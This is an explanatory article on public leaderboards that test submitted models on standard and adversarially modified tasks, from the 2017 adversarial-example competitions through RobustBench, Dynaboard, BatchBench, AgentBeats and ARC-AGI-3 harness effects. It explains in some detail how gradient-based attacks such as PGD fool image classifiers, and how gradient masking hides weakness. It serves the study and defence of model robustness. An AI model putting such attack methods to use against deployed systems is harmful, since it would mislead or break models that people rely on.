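# Public platforms that test submitted models on standard and adversarially modified tasks

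## What these platforms measure and where they came from

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Since 2017, several public platforms have accepted models from anyone, tested each one on an ordinary benchmark and then on a version altered to make models fail, and published the results. The first platform tested image classifiers. Later ones test language models and agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software).

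The second test exists because a model can score well on a standard benchmark and still fail almost completely on slightly modified inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that correctly labelled 95.2% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When an attack changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice, the network's accuracy fell to 3.5%.

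A reader of a table with two such columns has two questions to settle. The first is whether the scores can be trusted, given that test items leak, weak attacks make models look better than they are, and the scoring software can be cheated. The second is what trustworthy scores show about robustness, meaning how well a model's performance holds up when its input changes.

Official guidance is of limited help so far. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, excludes adversarial probing from its best-practice document.

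### From upload to published score

An imaginary classifier called Finch sorts photographs into ten classes. Its makers upload a submission consisting of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a few lines of code that load them. On another platform, the submission could be a file of predictions, a packaged program, or access to a model that keeps running on its makers' own machines. The platform's harness, the software that hands out tasks and collects answers, starts Finch in an isolated environment and feeds it 1,000 test photographs. The harness's scorer compares each answer with the correct label and counts 910 matches. The harness then repeats the test with altered photographs, and the platform adds Finch's results to its leaderboard, a published and usually ranked table.

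Real platforms differ considerably from this outline. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, collected 1,045 leaderboards for large general-purpose models and found five distinct workflows and eight types of recurring operational fault. Users of one prominent leaderboard complained of failed evaluations, outdated scores and wrongly tagged models, all problems unrelated to the quality of the models.

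Finch's 910 matches mean much less if its training data included the test photographs. The presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data is called contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: exact copies of test items, paraphrases of them, and data that only comes from the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. The third category is so broad that most classifiers trained on a benchmark's own training set would count as contaminated, and people usually worry about the other two.

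For language models, the worry is well founded. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, in a check of 20 benchmarks, some base models (models that have not yet had their final rounds of training) reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving those items zero credit lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains that keeping published items out of training data is hard because people copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and derived datasets soon after release.

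Platforms respond with a hidden test set, whose items or answers participants never see. NIST's AITE programme, covered in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026), works this way. Contamination also distorts the comparison between standard and adversarial scores. If Finch has memorised the original photographs but the altered ones are new, its standard score rises and it looks more fragile. If both sets have leaked, it can score well on both and look robust.

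### Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and the gap

A standard task is a benchmark item in its original form. Finch's standard accuracy, the share of these items it answers correctly, is 91.0%. A modified task is an item deliberately altered to make models fail, with a correct answer that is still known. For example, an attack might slightly change the pixel values in a photograph of a dog so that Finch answers "banana", even though a person still sees a dog. In *Dynaboard*, a paper on a platform for language models, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the text example of a "baaaad restuarant". The misspelled review is still negative, so a model that calls it positive has failed the modified task.

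The condition that the answer is still known rules out edits such as changing "bad" to "not bad", which ought to change the model's verdict. It also limits how far an image can be altered. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck. So a platform has to publish a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows about the model under test. For Finch, the threat model might let an attacker with full knowledge of the weights change any pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255.

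A threat model sets the limits that an attack must stay within. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*, the security researcher Carlini insists that the maker of a defence may set these limits but may not choose the attack. A defence that withstands one attack can fail against another within the same limits. For example, Mądry's group trained a network on pictures altered by a quick one-step attack, and it then scored 95.1% on pictures altered that way and 90.3% on unaltered ones. A slower, multi-step attack within the same limits reduced its score to 0.0%.

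Robust accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly under every alteration the threat model allows. In symbols, with *N* items, a set Δ of allowed changes and a classifier *f*:

robust accuracy = (1/*N*) × the number of items *i* for which *f*(*xᵢ* + δ) = *yᵢ* for every δ in Δ

A platform cannot test every perturbation δ, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Platforms therefore run some attacks and count the items the model still gets right under all of them. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack could find more failures.

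Suppose the platform runs two attacks on Finch. Finch still gets 600 photographs right after attack A and 580 after attack B, but it gets only 430 right after both, so its robust accuracy is 43.0%. Averaging over the attacks would have given 59.0%, and using only the more damaging attack would have given 58.0%. People have published both of these measures under similar names. The robustness gap is a model's standard score minus its score on the modified version of the same tasks, which for Finch is 91.0 − 43.0 = 48.0 percentage points.

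The gap is separate from the drop in ordinary accuracy that comes with training a model to resist attack. Mądry's group trained a second network, of the same design as the one that fell to 3.5%, on pictures altered by the multi-step attack. It scored 87.3% on ordinary pictures and 45.8% under direct attack, a gap of 41.5 points. The first network, which had ordinary training, scored 95.2% on ordinary pictures, so the drop in ordinary accuracy between the two networks was 7.9 points.

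### Three kinds of modification

Writers on robustness usually divide it into adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation, and natural robustness, which concerns noise and changed conditions, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes. Interpreting a leaderboard requires dividing the adversarial category further, into attacks aimed at the listed model and attacks aimed at a different model.

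A worst-case search starts from a standard item and looks for the change, within the threat model, that most degrades the submitted model's performance. Each model therefore faces different altered items. An attack designed around the peculiarities of one model or defence is called an adaptive attack.

A fixed altered set is a group of modified items that is prepared once and given to every submission. Adversarial SQuAD and AdvGLUE are well-known examples for text. If the items were found by attacking a different model, they are transferred attacks. A fixed set takes little compute to run and nominally treats all submissions equally, but its difficulty for a given model depends on which model its makers attacked to build it.

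Corruption tests use blur, sensor noise, bad weather or new photographs instead of an attacker's search, and they report an average score. ImageNet-C, for instance, applies 15 corruptions to 50,000 images. These tests only just fit the definition of a modified task because nobody chose the corruptions to hurt a model, but many leaderboards list their results beside the adversarial ones.

Mądry's more resistant network shows unusually clearly how much these scores can differ, because the pictures and the 8-step limit stay the same throughout. Each row gives the most damaging attack the group reported from that source.

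| What the network had to label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures | 87.3% |
| Pictures altered to fool an ordinarily trained copy | 85.6% |
| Pictures altered to fool an independent copy with the same resistant training | 64.2% |
| Pictures altered to fool the network itself | 45.8% |

A platform that used the second row as its fixed set would report a gap of under 2 points, while one that searched for attacks against the submitted model would report a gap of more than 41 points. Both gaps would be calculated correctly, but a comparison between models tested on these two platforms would mostly reflect the difference in attacks.

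Corruption scores are even further from measuring robustness to attack, because random changes to an input usually affect a model's output much less than deliberate ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a model that multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds the products. An attacker who can change each value by ε changes it in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the total by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, with an expected effect of zero and, if all the weights are equally large, a typical effect of about ε*m*√*n*. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so in this model the attacker shifts the output about 55 times as far as random noise typically does.

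Trained networks are more complicated than that, but they behave similarly. Goodfellow and his co-authors' digit classifier got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. Training it on randomly perturbed digits left the error between 86% and 91%, while training it on attacked digits lowered the error to 17.9%. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded from their experiments that the two are independent. A medical-image classifier in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) kept 92% of its standard score under common corruptions, but only 23% under a one-step attack and 18% under a multi-step one.

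Models can score lower on new photographs even when the photographs have not been altered. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that accuracy fell by roughly 11–14% on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for the large image benchmark ImageNet, while the ranking of models stayed the same. Some of any measured drop may therefore come from new items rather than from an attack.

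For computer-using agents, *AgentHijack* (2026) defines corruption robustness much as it is defined for images, as average success when the environment misbehaves. But it uses "adversarial robustness" differently, to mean how agents handle high-risk tasks such as illegal behaviour or leaking private data. This measures what an agent is willing to do, and there is no standard-task score to subtract it from.

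### The early competitions

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, carefully chosen change to an image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. The same altered images also tended to fool other networks, including ones trained on different pictures, which is why a fixed set of them can be used to test many models. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) counted 11 papers on adversarial examples in 2014 and 612 in 2017 in their competition proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*.

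Much of that work consisted of defences tested by their own inventors, who may have failed to break them because they used poor attacks. Google Brain responded with a contest at the 2017 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS), with independent teams on both sides. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how teams submitted programs for the organisers to run. The organisers ran 156 attacks on 5,000 secret images, clipped the altered images to keep them within the permitted size of change, and then ran 107 defences on them. The attackers could not query the defences, so all their attacks were transferred.

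The winning defence labelled 95.3% of the altered images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the attack that was most effective against it. The entry in 24th place had the highest worst-attack score, 53.6%. The organisers ranked entries by their average scores and calculated the worst-attack scores only afterwards. The averages were also higher because 65 of the 156 attacks had to force one particular wrong label, a harder task that made them much weaker. Like Finch's 58.0%, the 53.6% measures accuracy against one attack at a time, so the share of images labelled correctly under every attack can only have been the same or lower.

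The organisers of the 2018 contest wanted attacks that could adapt. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a chapter written after the event, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) explain that each attack could try up to 1,000 images per photograph on the target model but saw only the final label. The organisers also replaced accuracy with a score based on the size of the change needed to fool a model. For each image, they took the smallest change that fooled the model in any of the top five attacks, and the model's score was the median of these sizes over the images. The results of the two years therefore cannot be converted into each other. The contest drew over 3,000 submissions. When the organisers later gave attackers full access to the winning defences, little of the defences' improvement carried over.

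Mądry's group reversed the arrangement by supplying the model and inviting the public to attack it. For the *mnist challenge*, which opened in June 2017 and used handwritten digits, they published the network's design and training code but kept its weights secret. Participants emailed in altered copies of all 10,000 test images, and the best attack reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. The group then released the weights and kept the leaderboard open. With the weights public, one-step attacks reduced accuracy to about 96%, the strongest of the group's own starting entries to 89.62%, and the best attack by August 2021 to 88.00%. The network stayed the same over those four years, while people learned more about it. On the sister page for colour photographs, *cifar10 challenge*, the best transferred attack reduced accuracy to 63.39%, and by August 2018 attackers who knew the weights had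 reduced it to 44.71%. The digit challenge stopped taking submissions in May 2022.

RobustML tried to do something similar for every published defence at once. Its table gave each defence's threat model, its accuracy on ordinary inputs, the robustness its authors claimed, and links to any analyses by outsiders. The site ran no attacks of its own. For CIFAR-10 under the 8-step limit, it listed Mądry's network at 46% and a rival defence called thermometer encoding at 79%. Both figures came from the defences' own authors, and often nobody else had checked such claims. Croce and colleagues call RobustML a valuable contribution but found that outside evaluations came too rarely to keep it current, and its newest entries date from 2019. Their own leaderboard, RobustBench, runs a standard set of attacks on every model it lists and supplements the results with outside evaluations.

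## Choosing what participants submit and running it

An operator that attacks every listed model, as RobustBench does, needs submissions that can respond to new inputs. Some participants upload only their model's answers, which is not enough. Others submit the model's weights, a container (a program bundled with everything it needs to run), access to a model on someone else's machines, or a complete agent.

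| Submission | What the operator can check | Attacks the operator can run | Who pays for computing | What the participant can keep private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File of predictions | Whether the answers are right | Only ones made in advance, against other models | Participant | Model, code and training data |
| Weights | Scores on any data, at any later date | All, including those that use the model's internal workings | Operator | Training data and method |
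| Container | Scores on any data, plus speed and memory use | Repeated queries, and internal attacks if the program can be opened up | Operator | Training data, and sometimes the design |
| Access to a running model | The answers it gave on the day | Repeated queries, within the provider's limits and prices | Whoever holds the account | Weights, code and training data |
| Agent | Depends on which of its parts are open | Altered tasks, and hostile material in the agent's tools and surroundings | Varies, and often includes fees for model calls | Anything behind the agent's interface |

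Weights allow the strongest attacks. An operator who has them can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then alter the image in the direction that increases the error most. Mądry's group attacked its own resistant network this way. The operator can also test the model again years later with a better attack. But the operator cannot determine for certain from the weights what data the model was trained on, so contamination remains possible with all five forms of submission.

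Containers let participants choose their own software, but they can make it harder for the operator to attack the submitted models. A program that rounds pixel values, adds random noise or returns only a label hides information that the strongest attacks use. The operator then has to reverse-engineer the program or search by trial and error for inputs that fool the model, and a high robust accuracy may only mean that the search failed.

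Companies that sell access to their models often keep the weights private, so a platform that lists those models has to send its test items to the companies' servers. The platform's operator cannot confirm that a company ran the same model on the standard and modified versions of a task, or that a model's name still refers to the same model as last month. Each query also costs money, which limits how long an attack can search.

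An agent combines a model with tools and a program that decides when to use them, so some of its parts can be open and others closed. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for agents that do scientific research, sorts agents by what outsiders can do with them. If the code and the model's weights are both public, anyone can reproduce the whole result. If the code is public but calls a proprietary model, they can reproduce only part of it. If the agent is closed but other programs can call it, outsiders can verify its score but cannot reproduce its method. The lowest class contains agents that people can use only through a website or app. AstaBench also marks agents that used only the tools in the test environment, because their scores are not directly comparable with those of agents that had better tools.

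### Why a file of predictions rules out adaptive attacks

Suppose Finch's makers download 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 altered ones, run the classifier on their own computers and upload 2,000 labels. The platform needs almost no computing power to score the labels, and Finch stays private.

An adaptive attack on an image classifier is usually a loop. The attacker changes a picture, uses the model's output to choose the next change, and repeats this until the predicted label changes or time runs out. A file of predictions contains only Finch's outputs for 2,000 fixed pictures, so the attacker cannot use it to see the effect of a new change. Robust accuracy depends on the model's output for every change δ that the threat model allows, but the file contains the output for only one δ per photograph.

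If a platform accepts only predictions, the altered half of its test has to consist of corruptions or transferred attacks. Mądry's resistant network did far better against transferred attacks than against direct ones, so its scores on such a platform would have overstated its resistance to direct attacks. An operator could use the answers from each upload to choose new altered pictures for the next, but this allows only one query per picture per upload. Matching the 2018 NeurIPS contest, which gave attackers up to 1,000 queries per picture, could take 1,000 uploads.

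Prediction files also undermine the robustness gap, which should be the difference between two scores of one model. Finch's makers could label the ordinary photographs with their most accurate network and the altered ones with their most resistant network. With Mądry's two networks, they could report 95.2% on ordinary pictures and 85.6% on transferred attacks, although neither network achieves both. They could also label the altered photographs by hand, since a person can still recognize the dog.

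### Dynaboard's answer: upload the model

Dynaboard, which researchers at Facebook AI and Stanford built in 2021 for language models, required participants to upload the model itself. Ma and colleagues objected to leaderboards that relied on self-reported scores. They also wanted to compare old models with new ones, which was often impossible because the two had never been tested on the same data.

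A participant began by writing a handler, a short piece of code that accepts an input in the task's format and returns a prediction in the platform's format. For a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a language model widely used at the time, this took about ten lines. A command-line tool called Dynalab set up the code, tested it and sent it to the platform. All handlers followed the template of TorchServe, software that runs a model as a server, so the platform could call every model in the same way. Dynaboard's submission process also included a request for a model card, a document describing the model.

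The platform then ran the model in its own cloud. Every model ran on the same virtual hardware, with CPUs and no GPUs, and processed one example at a time, so speed (in examples per second) and average memory use could be compared. These figures mean little when participants measure them on their own machines.

The platform ran each model on all the datasets for its task. In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the ranking used three well-known datasets. The platform also ran the model on other datasets, including sets of stress tests, that did not count towards the ranking. It tested the model on texts with typing errors and paraphrases as well. Because the platform used the same uploaded model for every test, participants could not pick their best results or switch models between the ordinary and the altered texts.

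Dynaboard's most useful feature for adversarial testing was that the operator could run old models again. Dynaboard was part of Dynabench, a site where people wrote new examples in successive rounds and checked which ones fooled a model. Each round could produce a new test set. On an ordinary leaderboard, an older model would have no score on the new set unless its makers returned to supply one. On Dynaboard, the operator could run the stored model on the new set or apply a scoring method devised after the model was uploaded. A test set written after the upload also cannot have leaked into the model's training data, which protects against contamination better than asking participants to be careful.

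The operator paid for all this, which influenced the design. Ma and colleagues explain that people seldom ran models on GPUs in real time because it was too expensive. CPUs were adequate for the classifiers of 2021, but they would be too slow to be practical for today's largest language models.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, took over Dynabench in 2022. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, used a similar arrangement for language models with public weights. Participants named a model they had uploaded to the site, and Hugging Face ran the tests on its own machines. The complaints about failed runs and outdated scores that Zhao and colleagues described came from this leaderboard, where users had started thousands of discussions. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025. Stored models can be re-evaluated only while somebody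 maintains the machines and pays for the runs.

### General hosts, and what most leaderboards do

Organisers who do not want to build a platform can use a general host. Codabench, the successor to CodaLab, lets an organiser upload data and a scoring program, choose whether participants send predictions or code, and divide a competition into phases and tracks. EvalAI offers much the same service and also accepts containers. Ma and colleagues credited CodaLab and EvalAI with making it much easier to access models and reproduce claims about them, but said neither could easily run any model on any new dataset automatically, or measure the resources models use on standard hardware.

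On a general-purpose hosting platform, the organiser is responsible for the adversarial test. A competition that accepts only predictions has all the limits of a prediction file, however good the platform's software is. An organiser who wants an adaptive attack has to ask participants for code and write the attack into the evaluation.

Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, compared 24 leaderboards for models that generate or process text, images, speech and video. Thirteen of them accepted submissions and 17 made their evaluation data public. The overlap is more revealing:

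| | Evaluation data public | Evaluation data not public |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts submissions | 12 | 1 |
| Does not accept submissions | 5 | 6 |

Only the UGI Leaderboard, which ranks text generators, combined open submission with undisclosed test data. Of the other 12 leaderboards that accepted submissions, four rank models by public votes, so they are less exposed than the table suggests. For those four, "public" usually means that visitors write their own questions or choose from a known list. The remaining eight scored submitted models on published benchmarks, so a participant could train on the test. MTEB, a leaderboard for text embeddings (numerical representations of text), also let participants submit scores they had computed themselves. Five of the 24 entries belong to one evaluation company, Artificial Analysis, and none of those five accepted submissions.

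The survey is small and its leaderboards were chosen as representative examples, so the exact proportions should not be given much weight. Still, almost none of the leaderboards combined open entry with hidden test items, the combination a trustworthy public test most needs.

### BatchBench: private images and a public commit

*BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, 2026) describes a leaderboard that does combine the two. Laboratories treated cells with one of 2,000 chemical compounds, stained them and photographed them under a microscope, and a model has to name the compound from the image. Laboratories use different microscopes and procedures, so a model that works on images from one laboratory can fail on images from another. BatchBench resembles the corruption tests because nobody chose these differences to fool a model.

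The images come from 13 centres. Participants receive the images from nine centres for training and validation, and the leaderboard tests models on 46,150 images from the other four.

A participant submits the address of a public Git repository, which stores code with its full history, and a commit hash. The hash identifies one exact version, so the participant cannot quietly change the code after seeing the score. The repository must contain the training code and a Dockerfile, which has the instructions the evaluation server uses to build a container. The server then looks for two functions inside the container.

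The server first calls `adapt()` with all the test images and the centre, batch and plate each one came from, but without the labels, so that the model can adjust to them. Participants who do not use this option leave the function empty. The server then passes the same images to `predict()`, which must return one compound per image in the original order. The organisers complete the evaluation manually before they publish a score.

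The `adapt()` step noticeably improves accuracy. A standard image network without adaptation identified the right compound for 17.5% of the images. Recalculating some of the network's internal averages separately for each plate of cells raised accuracy to 24.4%, and the best of the eight starting entries reached 26.0%. These higher scores depend on having a large batch of unlabelled images before making predictions, so someone with a single new image should not expect the same benefit.

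The test set is only partly private. Topf and colleagues drew all its images from JUMP-CP, a public dataset, and kept secret only which images they sampled from the four reserved centres. The rules forbid participants to train on any data from those centres or to use pretrained models that were trained on it. The public training code helps others spot a breach, but it can't show all the data used to train someone else's pretrained model.

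The group also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which could not go through the container procedure because its weights are not public. The researchers instead sent the model ten images per request, along with the list of 2,000 compounds. It got 41 of the 46,150 images right, or 0.09%, where guessing would average 0.05%. The group published its code and the model's raw answers, so others can check the scoring, but they cannot rebuild the model from a commit. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the model's training data included JUMP-CP images.

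Readers cannot calculate a robustness gap from BatchBench, because the leaderboard does not report accuracy on new images from the training centres. Subtracting the test score from a score on the public images would be misleading. Eight control compounds with strong, well-known effects, by far the easiest to recognise, make up 51% of the public images but only 36% of the test images. If the unadapted network kept its test accuracy on each group of compounds, it would score 24.1% on the public mixture, compared with 17.5% on the test images. A model with these accuracies would therefore appear to lose 6.6 points even if it transferred perfectly to new laboratories.

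### AgentBeats: the test as another agent

Containers with two fixed functions suit image classifiers, but agents vary much more in how they work. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found that evaluation scripts were often written for a design that not every agent shared. Developers sometimes had to rewrite a benchmark's script to use it, which made it hard to tell whether a higher score came from a better agent or a changed test. According to AgentBeats, a platform that tries to solve this problem, a commercial agent might need ten separate adaptations to run on ten benchmarks. The adapted agent may no longer behave like the one customers use.

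*AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) proposes packaging the benchmark as an agent too. A judge agent holds the test environment, hands out tasks, collects the results and calculates the scores, while a subject agent tries to do the tasks. They communicate through A2A, a protocol from Google for passing tasks between agents, and reach tools through MCP, a protocol from Anthropic. A developer only has to make an agent compatible with these protocols once to enter it in any test on the platform. A judge agent can score answers with an ordinary answer key and fixed rules, so it doesn't have to rely on a language model's opinion.

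Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, built a judge of that simpler kind. It sends the subject a set of premises and a conclusion, and the subject must reply that the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The judge enforces a time limit, extracts the reply by a fixed rule and compares it with the answer key. It also records timeouts, program crashes and unreadable replies as separate types of failure. That record would be valuable in an adversarial test, because an alteration might make an agent run out of time without affecting its reasoning, and a single accuracy figure would not distinguish a timeout from a reasoning error.

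The group tested two agents on 203 problems, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. One reasoned in words and got 150 right, or 73.9%. The other translated each problem into a program for a logic solver, with up to three attempts to repair faulty code, and got 176 right, or 86.7%. The 12.8-point difference comes from what the developers built around the model, so neither score measures Gemini alone. A theorem prover confirmed the answer key for only 164 of the problems, some after automatic repairs, and the group flagged the other 39 for manual review.

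Liu and colleagues identify five modes of operation, meant to reconcile standard testing with participants' practical limits on openness, privacy and reproducibility. The AgentBeats tutorial describes a fairly open arrangement. The benchmark's author publishes the judge as a container and creates a public leaderboard repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. A participant packages and registers a subject agent, then writes a short configuration file that names the judge and the subject agent and gives settings such as the number of tasks. Uploading this file starts the test on GitHub's machines. The participant then proposes adding the results to the repository, and the results appear on the leaderboard only after the benchmark's author accepts them.

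Anyone with the configuration file and the two containers can repeat the run, provided that the containers still work and any outside model they call is still available. The person who starts the run supplies a key to a paid model service. In the tutorial's example, the judge and the subject both use this key, so participants can end up paying for the judge as well as their own agent. An author who packs test items into a judge's public container also publishes those items, so they can't serve as a hidden test.

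Liu and colleagues tested the platform in a five-month open competition. Independent participants entered 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 subject agents. They built judges in the first phase, then built subjects in the second to compete on a selection of the best judges. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) describes the final round, in which each subject had to take at least five tests from at least three categories, including coding, cybersecurity and agent safety. The organisers wanted one design that could adapt to different tasks, and told participants not to hardcode solutions to particular benchmarks or include lookup tables. Requiring several tests supports that rule, because a table of answers to one benchmark would not help with another.

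The turnout is good evidence that people can express many kinds of test in this format, but weaker evidence of the tests' quality, and most of the 298 judges did not go on to the second phase. Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled case study on coding agents. Its scores agreed with the public ones, and it added comparisons between agents that nobody had published. The agreement matters because an extra layer of protocols could easily have changed how the agents performed. It does not show whether the public scores were right, since a flawed test can give the same wrong result through either interface.

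A judge agent is useful for adversarial testing because it can respond to what the subject does. An author could write a judge that gives the subject each task in its original form, then a modified version chosen based on the subject's first attempt. This kind of adaptation isn't possible when participants submit only a file of predictions.

### How far the harness alone can move a score

Even under a standard protocol, the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The clearest measurements of this come from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on this benchmark in November 2026. But ARC Prize tests models in two setups, and scores can differ a lot between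 them. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model scored 62.7% at best in one setup and 99.9% in the other.

The two setups use the same games and model weights but differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they fit in the context window.

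ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra at six settings for how much reasoning it does:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

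The effect of the harness depends on the reasoning setting. Under the standard harness, changing that setting moves the score by as much as 45 points, while under the adapter all six results lie within about 3 points of one another. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum reasoning, the run cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 under the standard harness.

OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, arguing that commercial developers tune a harness to each model, whereas ARC Prize deliberately used a generic one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that leaving out company-specific settings kept the comparison fair.

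Both sides had a point, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. It uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. The distinction is easy to miss when the scores are quoted elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% score, although ARC Prize had published the 62.7% score on the same day.

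ARC Prize's own summary table can mislead in the same way. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, which matches the standard harness, and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, which can only come from the adapter. The difference looks like an improvement of 92 points in two months, but on the standard harness the improvement was about 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also includes entries from a public competition on the site Kaggle, which run under a third set of conditions with strict computing limits.

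A platform that publishes a robustness gap must keep all of this the same in both tests. If it ran the standard tasks through one of ARC Prize's setups and the modified tasks through the other, it could report a gap of 36 to 80 points for GPT-6 Astra because of the difference in setup alone.

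## Attacking submitted image classifiers

The maintainers of RobustBench, which opened in 2020, collect the weights of other people's image classifiers and run the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on each one. The leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet list each model's standard accuracy, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for it.

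### What counts as a successful attack

A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. For a picture *x* with correct label *y*, Croce and colleagues define a successful perturbation as a change δ that satisfies

argmax over *c* of *f*(*x* + δ)*_c* ≠ *y*, with δ ∈ Δ

Here *f*(·)*_c* is the score for class *c*, argmax picks the class with the highest score, and Δ is the set of changes the threat model allows. The attacker knows everything about the model.

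RobustBench measures the size of a change to an image in two ways. The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each colour value separately. The ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the limits for both CIFAR datasets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. ImageNet has only an ℓ∞ limit, 4/255. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier researchers, who had chosen them so that the correct label should stay the same.

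The two CIFAR limits allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values of a picture by the full 8 steps produces an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attack can change each value by only about 2.3 steps if it changes all values equally, but it can change a single value by 127 steps if it changes nothing else. Robust accuracies from the two leaderboards are therefore not comparable.

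Because an attack can miss a change that would have worked, the share of pictures a model still labels correctly under attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that covers every allowed change. For one five-layer network on RobustBench, AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 32.64% on CIFAR-10 and a proof gives a lower bound of 32.24%. However, the network labels only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly. For networks not trained with a proof in mind, the lower bound is often far too low to be useful, so the leaderboards rank models by upper bounds.

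### Following the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers build on projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker chooses a loss *L*, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and calculates its gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each colour value. The attacker then moves the picture in the direction that increases the loss, brings it back inside the limit, and repeats. For an ℓ∞ attack, one step is

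*x*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = *P*( *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign ∇*L*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) )

where *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after *k* steps, η is the step size, and *P* replaces a picture that has left the permitted region with the nearest one inside it. Only the gradient's sign matters here, because every colour value has the same separate allowance.

Suppose a colour value starts at 100 out of 255, and the attack can change it by at most 8, in steps of 3. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 103, then 106, then 108, because 109 would exceed the limit. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 105, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make.

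PGD can still fail badly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed much of this failure to the fixed step size and the usual choice of loss. The best step size differs from model to model, and the loss tends to level off after a few steps, so a large number of steps is weak evidence that an attack is strong.

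The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log *p_y*, where *p_y* is the probability the model gives the correct label. Its gradient almost vanishes when *p_y* is close to 1. For example, a model that gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, the first being correct, has *p_y* ≈ 0.87. If its makers multiply all its scores by 100, it still classifies every image the same way, but 1 − *p_y* is now about *e*⁻²⁰⁰, which the computer rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the gradients no longer help the attacker even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

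A real defence can appear robust under one attack and be much less accurate under another. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network classified 81.30% of unmodified images correctly and 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack. An attack with a different loss reduced its accuracy to 41.16%.

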